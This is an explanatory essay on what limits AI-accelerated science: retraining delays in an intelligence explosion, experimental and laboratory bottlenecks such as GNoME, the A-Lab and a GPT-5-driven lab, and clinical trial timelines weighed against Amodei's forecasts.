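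AI companies could shorten training runs by using some of their software progress to train models with less computation. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this would delay acceleration. His rough central estimate is that once AI does all AI research, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If every generation also has to be trained from scratch, training must become twice as fast as well. A sixth doubling achieves this if the company uses it to train an equally capable model with half the computation. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer but does not stop. The delay is much bigger in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

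Davidson also simulated the feedback loop from the day AI takes over all AI research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as it did when he wrote. The table shows how many months pass before software quality becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
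| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Part of the delay arises because half of the computing goes to training and only half to finding better algorithms, which would slow research even if training took no time. The delay is also larger than in the 20% calculation because the simulation assumes that training runs are still long when automation arrives, whereas the 20% calculation assumes that companies have been shortening them as progress sped up. The simulation therefore applies better if full automation arrives suddenly, and the 20% figure if it arrives gradually.

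Both calculations assume that halving the computation halves the time. This should hold for a training method that needs half as many updates, but it may not hold for one that needs the same number of updates with less computation in each, because every update takes chips some minimum time. Davidson notes that retraining could cause a much larger slowdown if companies cannot spread training over enough chips.

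However, companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example with better tools, better prompts or further training of the finished model. Davidson left these improvements out but thinks they might allow a very fast intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists them among the possible workarounds but finds no direct evidence on how much they can improve a model.

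### Ways to shorten a wait

Simulations can replace some physical tests, as in the robot factory, and many can run at once. They work best where scientists know the governing equations and can solve them quickly. Scientists often know too little about living things to do this, and a simulated mouse built on today's theories of ageing cannot show where those theories are wrong. Simulations can also take a long time. A computer simulating a protein atom by atom typically advances about a femtosecond at a time, and a millisecond contains a trillion femtoseconds. At a million steps a second, simulating a millisecond would take nearly 12 days. A second computer could simulate another protein but would not speed up the first run, because each step needs the positions from the last one.

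Faster instruments shorten the experiment itself. Ultrasonic machines can load a metal sample about 20,000 times a second, so a billion cycles take 14 hours instead of 19 months. But the vibration heats the metal, and there is no time for the corrosion that weakens real bridges over the years. Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under long hours of artificial light. They still have to grow a new variety in fields through dry and wet years to learn how it yields in each.

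Engineers who test electronics often use heat to speed up wear. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so raising the temperature by 40°C would fit a year of ageing into 23 days. The result is misleading if the heat softens a plastic part that would have been fine at room temperature.

Engineers can estimate a failure rate sooner by testing many parts for a short time. If a part fails on average once in 100,000 hours, testing 1,000 of them for 100 hours should produce about one failure, the same as running a single part for 11 years. Testing in parallel saves calendar time in this way only when failures are equally likely at any age. Tests on a thousand new bearings show nothing about how bearings wear out after ten years, and studies of a thousand young mice show little about old age.

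Researchers can shorten some waits by using proxies, which are early measurements that predict a late result. In ageing research, for example, they can estimate an animal's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA instead of waiting for it to die. But a drug might change the marks without lengthening life, and to rule that out someone has to wait for the animals to die at least once. If the proxy also works for later drugs, that one wait can replace many others. It may fail for a drug that acts in a new way, because the marks may no longer predict survival.

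AI researchers use small training runs as proxies for large ones. Extrapolating from very small models already works for some questions, and more research may improve it. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of what small runs can miss. Its gains are large when training uses a lot of computation but relatively small when training uses little, so a laboratory that ran only small tests might have passed it over.

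## Choosing hypotheses and testing them in the laboratory

AI can now produce some hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), immunologists showed OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro their data from experiments on immune cells. Within minutes, it offered insights into the mechanism that they had missed despite their expertise, and suggested further experiments. They still had to run several of those before they could publish. But good choices about what to test reduce the number of experiments a discovery takes, so AI can partly relieve a shortage of laboratory capacity without doing any laboratory work itself.

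### A ranked list of things to test

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this choice for problems such as finding a small molecule that binds to a protein. If chemists can include or leave out each of 20 building blocks, they have 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million. They use theory, intuition or AI to predict each combination's chance of success, then test the combinations in order, starting with the most likely. They stop when one works, or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test.

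If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000, only candidates with at least a 5% chance of success are worth testing. The table compares a hypothetical older ranking with one from an AI that separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply.

| | Old ranking | AI ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chances of the first six candidates | 10%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5% | 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% |
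| Candidates worth testing | 6 | 4 |
| Chance that the search succeeds | 37% | 59% |
| Average tests per search | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Average tests per discovery | 12.9 | 4.3 |

With the AI ranking, all four tests fail with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 41%. The average number of tests per search is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each candidate, 1 + 0.6 + 0.48 + 0.43 = 2.5. Dividing this by the 59% chance of success gives 4.3 tests per discovery, including those run in failed searches.

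Now suppose that each test takes a week and that chemists used to need five weeks to rank the candidates. A discovery then took 26 weeks on average, about half of them spent on testing. If AI ranks the candidates instantly, a discovery takes 4.3 weeks, all spent on testing. Even a perfect ranking could save only another 3.3 weeks, because somebody still has to run at least one test, and any further speedup would have to come from faster tests.

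Better prediction can increase the total amount of testing as well as reduce it. If the best candidate for another disease had only a 3% chance, the company would not test anything, but it would run a test if an AI found a candidate with a 20% chance. *Superhuman science*, an earlier model by the same economists, reaches the same conclusion about the demand for testing. In both models the gains from AI depend partly on testing capacity, and the 2023 paper warns that society may miss those gains without significant investment in that capacity.

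How a laboratory should use the ranking also depends on how long a test takes. Testing one candidate at a time saves money because the search can stop at the first success, while testing a batch saves time. In the example, the best batch contains only the top two candidates. It succeeds 52% of the time and earns $420,000 on average, compared with $464,000 for testing one at a time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the batch is better only if a test takes about four years or more. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sequential search suits fast tests and large batches suit slow ones. They suggest that better prediction could lead laboratories to invest in fast, sequential testing, which is one argument for automated laboratories.

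### Four stages multiplied together

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, place this search inside a longer process with four stages. A team first finds a question, such as why no known drug fits a faulty protein. It then needs an idea about what kind of molecule might fit, a design for a particular molecule, and a test. Their formula multiplies the stages together:

discoveries per scientist = chance of a question × chance of an idea × chance that a test succeeds × tests per scientist

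If a team has an 80% chance of finding a question each month, a 50% chance of having an idea and a 5% success rate in testing, and each scientist runs two tests a month, it averages 0.04 discoveries per scientist per month, or one per scientist every 25 months.

Multiplying the stages together does not by itself cap output, as in the σ = 1 case, although Agrawal and colleagues describe any weak stage as a bottleneck. The cap arises, as in Kremer's O-ring model, because some factors cannot exceed 100%, in this case the first three, which are probabilities. If AI perfected all three, output would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 2 × 20 = 50, to two discoveries a month, and stay there until scientists could run more tests. Most of that gain comes from the success rate in testing, so better prediction has the most room to raise output in fields where nearly all tests fail today.

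The cap limits the number of discoveries per test, not their value. An AI might pick candidates that are worth ten times as much when they work. In the 2023 model, researchers choosing between two candidates with the same expected value should first test the one that is less likely to work but worth more if it does, because a success ends the search.

The model's account of steady growth relies on an approximation that fails if AI makes new ideas much more likely. The exact chance that a team finds an idea is 1 − e^(−βZ), where Z is the stock of existing ideas and β measures how good the team is at combining them. Agrawal and colleagues replace this with βZ, which is nearly the same when βZ is small. This makes discoveries proportional to the stock of ideas, so a fixed number of scientists can keep growth steady. But if AI raised βZ to 2, the approximation would give a 200% chance of an idea,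 while the exact formula would give 86%. More knowledge would then add very little to that chance, and growth would slow.

AI improves some stages of research more than others. *AI in Science* cites three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI, according to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Problems at the design stage often meet these conditions. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes how the same improvement at this stage affects fields differently. In drug discovery, AI screens billions of molecules, and the bottleneck moves to testing. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to decide what to build and then manufacture it reliably. Software has fewer such limits because most of its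 testing happens on a computer.

When tests are physical, making design easier can increase the demand for people. *AI in Science* cites a finding that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's predictions after its release.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Materials science fits Hassabis's conditions well, because physicists can calculate whether a proposed crystal should hold together. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them theoretically stable. A crystal is theoretically stable if it cannot lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. Making a sample of a predicted material can take months of experiments.

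Chemists have made very few of the crystals that GNoME predicted. GNoME's developers counted 736 that other laboratories had made independently, about 0.2% of the stable ones. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared a different GNoME set, of 554,054 structures, with a database of known crystals and found 17 that chemists had made recently. Neither count is a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

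There are reasons to expect many failures, though. The standard calculations apply at absolute zero and often favour crystals that chemists cannot make. They also usually assume that every atom has a fixed place, whereas many real crystals contain a random mixture of elements. GNoME's proposals are also very different from the crystals chemists have experience with. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 proposals that DeepMind had released and found that only 3.6% used a combination of elements known from crystals recorded since 1980. DeepMind selected those 5,000 by a rule it has not fully described, so they may be more unusual than the rest.

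A second prediction can help with this. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) ranked unmade crystals from GNoME and two other databases by how likely a laboratory was to succeed in making them. Several hundred scored highly. The team, most of whom work for the materials company Altrove, tried to make 16 targets in three days of experiments and succeeded with seven. This is an example of the ranked search in the 2023 model, and it took 2.3 attempts per success. But we can infer little from it about the hundreds of thousands of crystals that scored lower.

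The best-known attempt to automate the synthesis of materials is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays. As first reported, it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a figure that *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) repeats. Critics led by Josh Leeman questioned whether its software, which compares a sample's X-ray pattern with the pattern a proposed structure should produce, could identify the products reliably. A new, ordered crystal can have a pattern much like that of a known one in which the same elements are mixed at random, and the critics objected that the A-Lab had neglected this possibility.

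*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2026 correction, prompted by the dispute, that upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes and marks the other four as inconclusive. This lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 compounds from 57 targets. The correction also narrows "new" to mean new to the platform that predicted the compounds. The robots did run the campaign and make most of the targets, but the A-Lab is much weaker evidence that AI can discover materials unknown to science.

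The dispute also concerns the 2023 model's assumption that a positive test is always right. If a machine wrongly reports a success, the search stops too early and somebody has to find the mistake later. Faster testing is worth less if experts have to spend time checking the results.

At the A-Lab's pace of 3.4 targets a day, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try to make all 380,000 stable GNoME crystals, and a hundred laboratories would need about three years. Money could therefore solve the problem of testing so many candidates, by paying for more laboratories. Finding out which crystals are useful is harder, because GNoME predicts whether they are stable, not whether they are useful. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's proposals combined novelty, credibility and usefulness.

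Critics have also disputed predictions of usefulness. *AI in Science* describes a project by Meta and Georgia Tech that used 40 million simulations to look for porous crystals that capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics doubted that the crystals it identified would bind carbon dioxide well enough, and one of the project's researchers replied that the team had never set out to identify new materials conclusively. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory is no evidence either way, because MIT, where he was a student, disavowed it.

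### What automated laboratories can do

Automated or "self-driving" laboratories connect robots to a program that chooses the next experiment. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists examples that make tiny light-emitting crystals, search for inorganic materials or send a robot from bench to bench in place of a chemist. Each covers a narrow range of experiments. The mobile robot linked eight stations and spent eight days adjusting ten variables to get more hydrogen from water. *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis* reports that the robot took two years to develop, and that most automated chemistry equipment is expensive and must be extensively reconfigured for a new procedure.

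Biology laboratories have a similar pattern. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, a system called SAMPLE designed and tested enzymes without human help and found versions that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the enzymes it started with. Its developers expect the approach to work for other properties but had shown it only for heat stability. A review, *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, reports early success in narrow tasks such as improving enzymes and describes engineering whole cells as the next step.

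The cost per experiment depends heavily on how often the laboratory repeats the same kind of work. A robot that costs $1 million and lasts five years adds about $3 to each experiment if it runs 200 a day, but about $270 if it runs two. Robots are therefore better suited to experiments that fit into small wells on a plastic plate and differ only in what goes into each well. A biologist who needs a different procedure every week gets much less from the same robot.

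AI can also speed up testing by finding proxies for slow measurements. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a battery study that screened 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days. The researchers predicted each battery's lifespan from its first charging cycles instead of wearing every battery out, then validated the result. In the four-stage formula, this raises the number of tests per scientist, the only factor not capped at 100%.

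### A language model directing a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the largest published test of a language model in charge of a laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The method mixes DNA with an extract of broken-up bacteria and about a dozen or more chemicals, and the yield depends on the recipe.

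GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 recipes in four copies. A program checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design. Robots then mixed the ingredients, kept most plates warm for 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each recipe had made. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. It completed six rounds in six months, covering 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. Only two plates had fundamental design errors.

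The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Only part of the saving came from GPT-5. The bacterial extract and the DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the previous record-holding recipe, and the robots' standard procedure used less of both. At the old yield, that change alone would have cut the cost to roughly $560 a gram, which is about half of the total saving. GPT-5 found cheap mixtures that gave a high yield even with less extract and DNA.

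People also changed the experiment along the way. They diluted some ingredients after GPT-5 identified large differences between the results from copies of the same recipe, and they bought chemicals it had requested. Before the fourth round, they improved the extract and the DNA and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning. A second run with the same robots and a conventional search program would help to measure this. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, one such program, a statistical method for choosing tests, raised yields two- to ninefold in four rounds, although from different starting points. ChatGPT-4 wrote the code for that method but did not choose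 the recipes.

Much of the physical work remained manual. Staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines and wrote all the robots' programs. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, which produced the record of $422. The same recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. The plate tests were fast but predicted tube yields imperfectly. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in plates had the second-lowest yield in tubes, though the plate measurements were noisy.

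The laboratory ran many experiments, about 200 recipes a day, but its rounds were slow. The last three took two months, or about 20 days each, although a reaction normally needed only 20 hours. In the 2023 model's terms, this was a search in large batches. If staff had been able to prepare the ingredients every day, GPT-5 could in principle have received daily results and revised its plans 60 times in those two months instead of three, at the same daily output.

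The results may not carry over to other proteins. The team tried one of its best recipes on 12 others. Six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the project covered one protein and one production system, and that the work still needs experienced operators.

Each reaction was only 20 millionths of a litre, so it used about three cents' worth of chemicals, extract and DNA, not counting plates, robots and staff. Smith and colleagues observe that in automated laboratories, supplies cost more than personnel. Once robots do the pipetting, the materials each experiment uses up therefore become the scarce input, rather than technicians' time. AI can still help by finding ways to use less of them, as GPT-5 did with recipes that need less of the expensive ingredients per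 gram of protein.

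## Clinical trials and the development of new drugs

Drug development separates thinking from testing more clearly than most research, and companies and regulators record how long each stage takes. Work before human trials starts from a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and ends with animal tests. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, typically in one or two hundred patients, and phase III trials try to confirm this in hundreds or thousands. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

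### Time, cost and success at each stage

| Stage | Average time | Cost per drug tested | Share that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From target to the end of animal tests | 5.5 years | $18.5 million | 35% |
| Phase I | 14.8 months | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase II | 30 months | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase III | 28.5 months | $255 million | 58% |
| Gaps between trials and before the application | 16.5 months | | |
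| FDA review | 11.7 months | | 91% |

No single source covers the whole path. The trial and review times come from *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2020) and are averages calculated by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development for drugs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. The three trials take 73.3 of the 89.8 months before the application, which leaves 16.5 for the gaps. The first row comes from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly. The trial costs, in 2013 dollars, come from a 2016 study of ten companies by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. The success rates come from an analysis of 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association.

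The rows add up to 14 years, within the 12 to 15 years that OpenAI gives for the path from research to approval. Multiplying the last four success rates shows that a drug entering phase I has a 7.9% chance of approval. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an earlier BIO analysis that put this chance at 9.6% for 2006 to 2015, and at 6.2% for psychiatric drugs. These rates depend on which projects a database includes. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 trial records to reduce this selection bias, and some of its results differ considerably from earlier estimates.

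Development has not become faster since the Tufts study. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, puts the time from phase I to approval at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). But drugs approved in 2025 typically entered phase I around 2015, too early for recent AI to have helped much.

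### Recruiting, treating, reporting and reviewing

| Interval | Typical length | What mostly determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an agreed trial plan to the first patient | 7 months in phase III | Contracts, ethics approval, hospital staff |
| Recruiting patients | 16 months | How many patients the trial needs and how fast hospitals find them |
| Treating and following the last patients to join | About 12 months in phase III | The disease and the outcome measured |
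| Writing the report | 5 months, or 7 in cancer | Analysis and company procedures |
| FDA review | 10 to 12 months | The regulator |

These intervals come from different samples, and some overlap with the gaps in the first table. The start-up time of 211 days is the Tufts average for 2016 to 2021, up from 163 days for 2011 to 2015, as reported in CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD*. CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration* gives the reporting times. The 12 months of treatment and follow-up come from subtracting 16.3 months of recruitment from a 28.5-month phase III trial, IQVIA's average for 2025. Actual treatment times range from a few weeks for an infection to several years for a disease of old age.

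Gaps between trials add more time, as companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and find money for the next trial. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that these gaps took 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9, by OpenAI's figures.

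### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Demis Hassabis, quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, has suggested that AI could cut the design of a drug from years to months or even weeks. If all the work before human trials took no time, developing a drug would take 8.5 years instead of 14, which is 1.65 times as fast.

AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. The next table applies the costs and success rates above, assuming one trial per phase. (Many companies run several.)

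| What AI improves | Approvals per 100 drugs entering phase I | Approvals per 100 trials | Trial costs per approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.9 | 4.7 | $1.20 billion |
| Phase I success, from 52% to 75% | 11.4 | 5.8 | $1.10 billion |
| Phase II success, from 29% to 58% | 15.7 | 8.6 | $0.84 billion |
| Both | 22.7 | 10.4 | $0.79 billion |

A higher phase I success rate alone saves little money, because it sends more drugs into phases II and III, where most still fail. Doubling the phase II success rate produces 83% more approvals from the same number of trials.

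Over a few decades, doubling the phase II success rate would lead to more approved drugs than instant discovery would. Suppose companies now win 50 approvals a year. With instant discovery, drugs still in the laboratory would move into trials at once, which would eventually add 275 drugs (5.5 years' worth) to the total approved. The gain would stop there, because annual approvals would return to 50. Doubling phase II success, with the same number of trials, would add about 42 approvals every year, but only after 14 years, when the first better-designed drugs had gone through the whole process. The total gain would overtake that of instant discovery around year 20 and reach nearly 1,100 drugs by year 40.

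This comparison keeps the number of trials fixed, but faster and cheaper discovery would also supply more candidates to test. Those candidates help only if someone can pay to test them. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising drug to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop (Century of Bio, *AI Versus Eroom's Law*). If his experience is typical, approvals per trial matter more than the number of candidates.

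Better drugs cannot prevent every failure, however. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 new treatments in phase III, which found that 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% occurred because the treatment did not work well enough. The causes of the other failures can include side effects, poor recruitment and lack of money. If AI had prevented every failure due to poor efficacy and no others, the success rate would have risen from 46% to 77%.

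### How AI-designed drugs have fared

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I, of which 21 succeeded. In phase II, four of ten succeeded. With only ten drugs, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so AI could be more than doubling phase II success or making no difference.

In a newer comparison of small companies, Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I over the latest three-year window, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. The AI-enabled programmes did about as well as the others in phase II, and too few had completed phase III to analyse. This sample was also small, because IQVIA counted only programmes whose use of AI it had verified. Success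 rates across the industry did not change.

If these results hold up, they match the second row of the table above. Equal success in phase II is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the extra drugs that passed phase I were no worse than the rest. But phase I mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug. Most of the AI programmes designed molecules for targets that biologists already knew, which may have made the drugs more likely to succeed regardless of who designed them. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of choosing known targets.

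Rentosertib is unusual because AI picked both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. *AI Meets IPF* reports that the first tests in people came 30 months after the project began. That is about three years sooner than the average in the first table.

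*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase II, which included 71 patients in China. Patients were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on average among those taking 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on placebo.

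Each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a range of roughly −11 to 249, so the trial does not rule out that the drug has no effect on breathing. The 60 mg group also did best of the three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it really is. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that data on patients' quality of life were inconclusive and that the researchers want larger and longer trials. The phase III trials behind nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease, followed about 1,000 patients for a year, and AI can't shorten that follow-up, although it got rentosertib to its first patients quickly.

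### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that very capable AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He expects this AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses", to design experiments, direct robots and human assistants, and invent new methods, as well as analyse data.

Amodei claims that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because talent seems to limit them more than money or laboratory time does. The same few people often make several of them, frequently on small budgets. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei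 also believes that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others finish.

Amodei's argument about overlooked ideas is stronger for research tools than for treatments. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be programmed to cut chosen DNA, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. If an AI had spotted the idea in 1990, the discovery would have come two decades sooner, but most of the 11 years of development after it would still have been needed. There may also be fewer overlooked ideas than Amodei assumes, since nobody can count those that remain. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, the biotechnology founder Martin Borch Jensen objects that some questions need data that laboratories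 cannot produce in bulk.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a company needs a huge study to tell its effect from chance and to weigh it against side effects. He expects much better drugs to take about a year from start to finish. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that larger effects allow smaller and cheaper trials.

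Statistics support this up to a point. Under the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), a trial with two equal groups needs about

31.4 × (spread between patients / effect of the drug)² patients

The trial needs 785 patients if the drug's effect is a fifth of the spread in patients' outcomes, but only 49 if the effect is four times as large. A company that recruits 49 patients a month would then finish recruiting in one month instead of 16. If each patient needs a year of treatment after that, the trial takes 13 months instead of 28.

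Showing that a drug is safe can require a large trial, however well the drug works. If none of the 25 patients who got the drug has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. To rule out a harm that affects more than one person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. A regulator might accept the uncertainty of a small trial for a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but not for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

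### Covid vaccines and other fast trials

Amodei's main example is the Covid vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and should arguably have taken about two months. According to Applied Clinical Trials, immunological and anti-infective drugs usually take about eight years to get from first human trial to approval, and a phase III vaccine trial alone usually takes three years. The vaccines therefore show that companies and regulators can skip most of the usual wait.

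Covid-19 vaccines are a less convincing example of small trials. The Pfizer vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, yet its main trial needed roughly 43,000 participants because few people catch a given disease within a few months. The trial was quick because the virus was spreading fast, which soon produced 170 cases to compare, 162 of them in the placebo group. Governments had also promised to buy doses in advance, companies built factories before they had results, and volunteers were plentiful. Regulators first authorised the vaccine for emergency use, and full US approval followed in 2021. Few of these conditions would hold for ten new drugs at once, let alone a thousand.

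Ordinary drugs can also reach approval quickly. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues studied non-Covid drugs approved from 2020 to 2024. The median time from phase I to first approval was about eight years, but the fastest tenth of cancer drugs took less than 4.9 years. Sotorasib, which treats lung cancers with a particular mutation, took 2.8 years, including about five months of FDA review. Its phase I trial expanded into phase II without a gap.

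Sotorasib only partly supports Amodei's explanation. It shrank tumours in about 36% of patients, which is useful but not a cure. Approval was fast in large part because the FDA accepted tumour shrinkage as a sign of benefit before anyone knew whether patients would live longer. Part of the waiting therefore came after the drug was on the market, because the company still had to run a confirmatory trial. In 2023 the FDA declined to grant full approval on the results.

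### Diseases that take years to show an effect

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Results in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict human responses so well that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. But the trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to occur. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

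The example shows that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but Amodei's claim is about the size of a drug's effect. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. A trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 250 fractures, or roughly 4,800 patients over three years. A trial of a drug that prevents 80% needs only about a dozen fractures, which 1,000 patients would have in a year. A very effective drug would therefore shorten even osteoporosis trials, though a one-year trial could not show whether the benefit lasts.

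A large effect helps much less when the outcome takes years to appear. If a drug prevents dementia in people who take it at 50, treated and untreated people will look alike for a decade or more, and a trial of any size would show little difference in that time. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei recognises this and says reliable biological markers of ageing may be what the field most needs. Such a marker would be a surrogate endpoint, a proxy that a regulator accepts in place of the real outcome.

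The lack of accepted surrogates also affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. By the study's estimate, bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI designs better drugs for every disease but trials stay as they are, money may go mainly to diseases where trials produce results quickly.

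### What reform could shorten

By a rough count, organisation, recruitment and regulation account for 60% of the 8.5 years from first trial to approval. Without the FDA's review and the gaps between trials, the average drug would take 73 months instead of 101.5. If every patient in phases II and III also joined on the first day, saving 16 months in each phase, about 41 months would remain, or 3.4 years, which is close to the 2.8 years sotorasib took. No reform could eliminate all of the delay, since somebody has to read the results, and patients with a rare disease are hard to find under any rules.

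These differences matter for Amodei's forecast because it allows for a few tries at each drug. If trials take 8.5 years, as they do now, a decade has room for only one full round, even if AI designs the drug on the first day. It has room for nearly three rounds at 3.4 years each and ten at one year each. His compressed century of medicine therefore depends on major reform as well as better drugs, except where an early trial gives an unusually clear answer.

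*Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regulatory reform, warning that without it AI will "jam or overload" the system with new candidates. It proposes that regulators set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, surrogate endpoints, and comparison groups built from existing patient data. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) agrees that the FDA must move faster, but argues that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. The FDA's emerging approach is to test whether a model is credible for the specific decision it supports. This takes time because someone has to compare the model's predictions with real patients' outcomes.

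Other changes that could speed up trials need no new science. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. The United States typically requires both an ethics review and an application to the FDA. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. It took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo blames data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than missing science.

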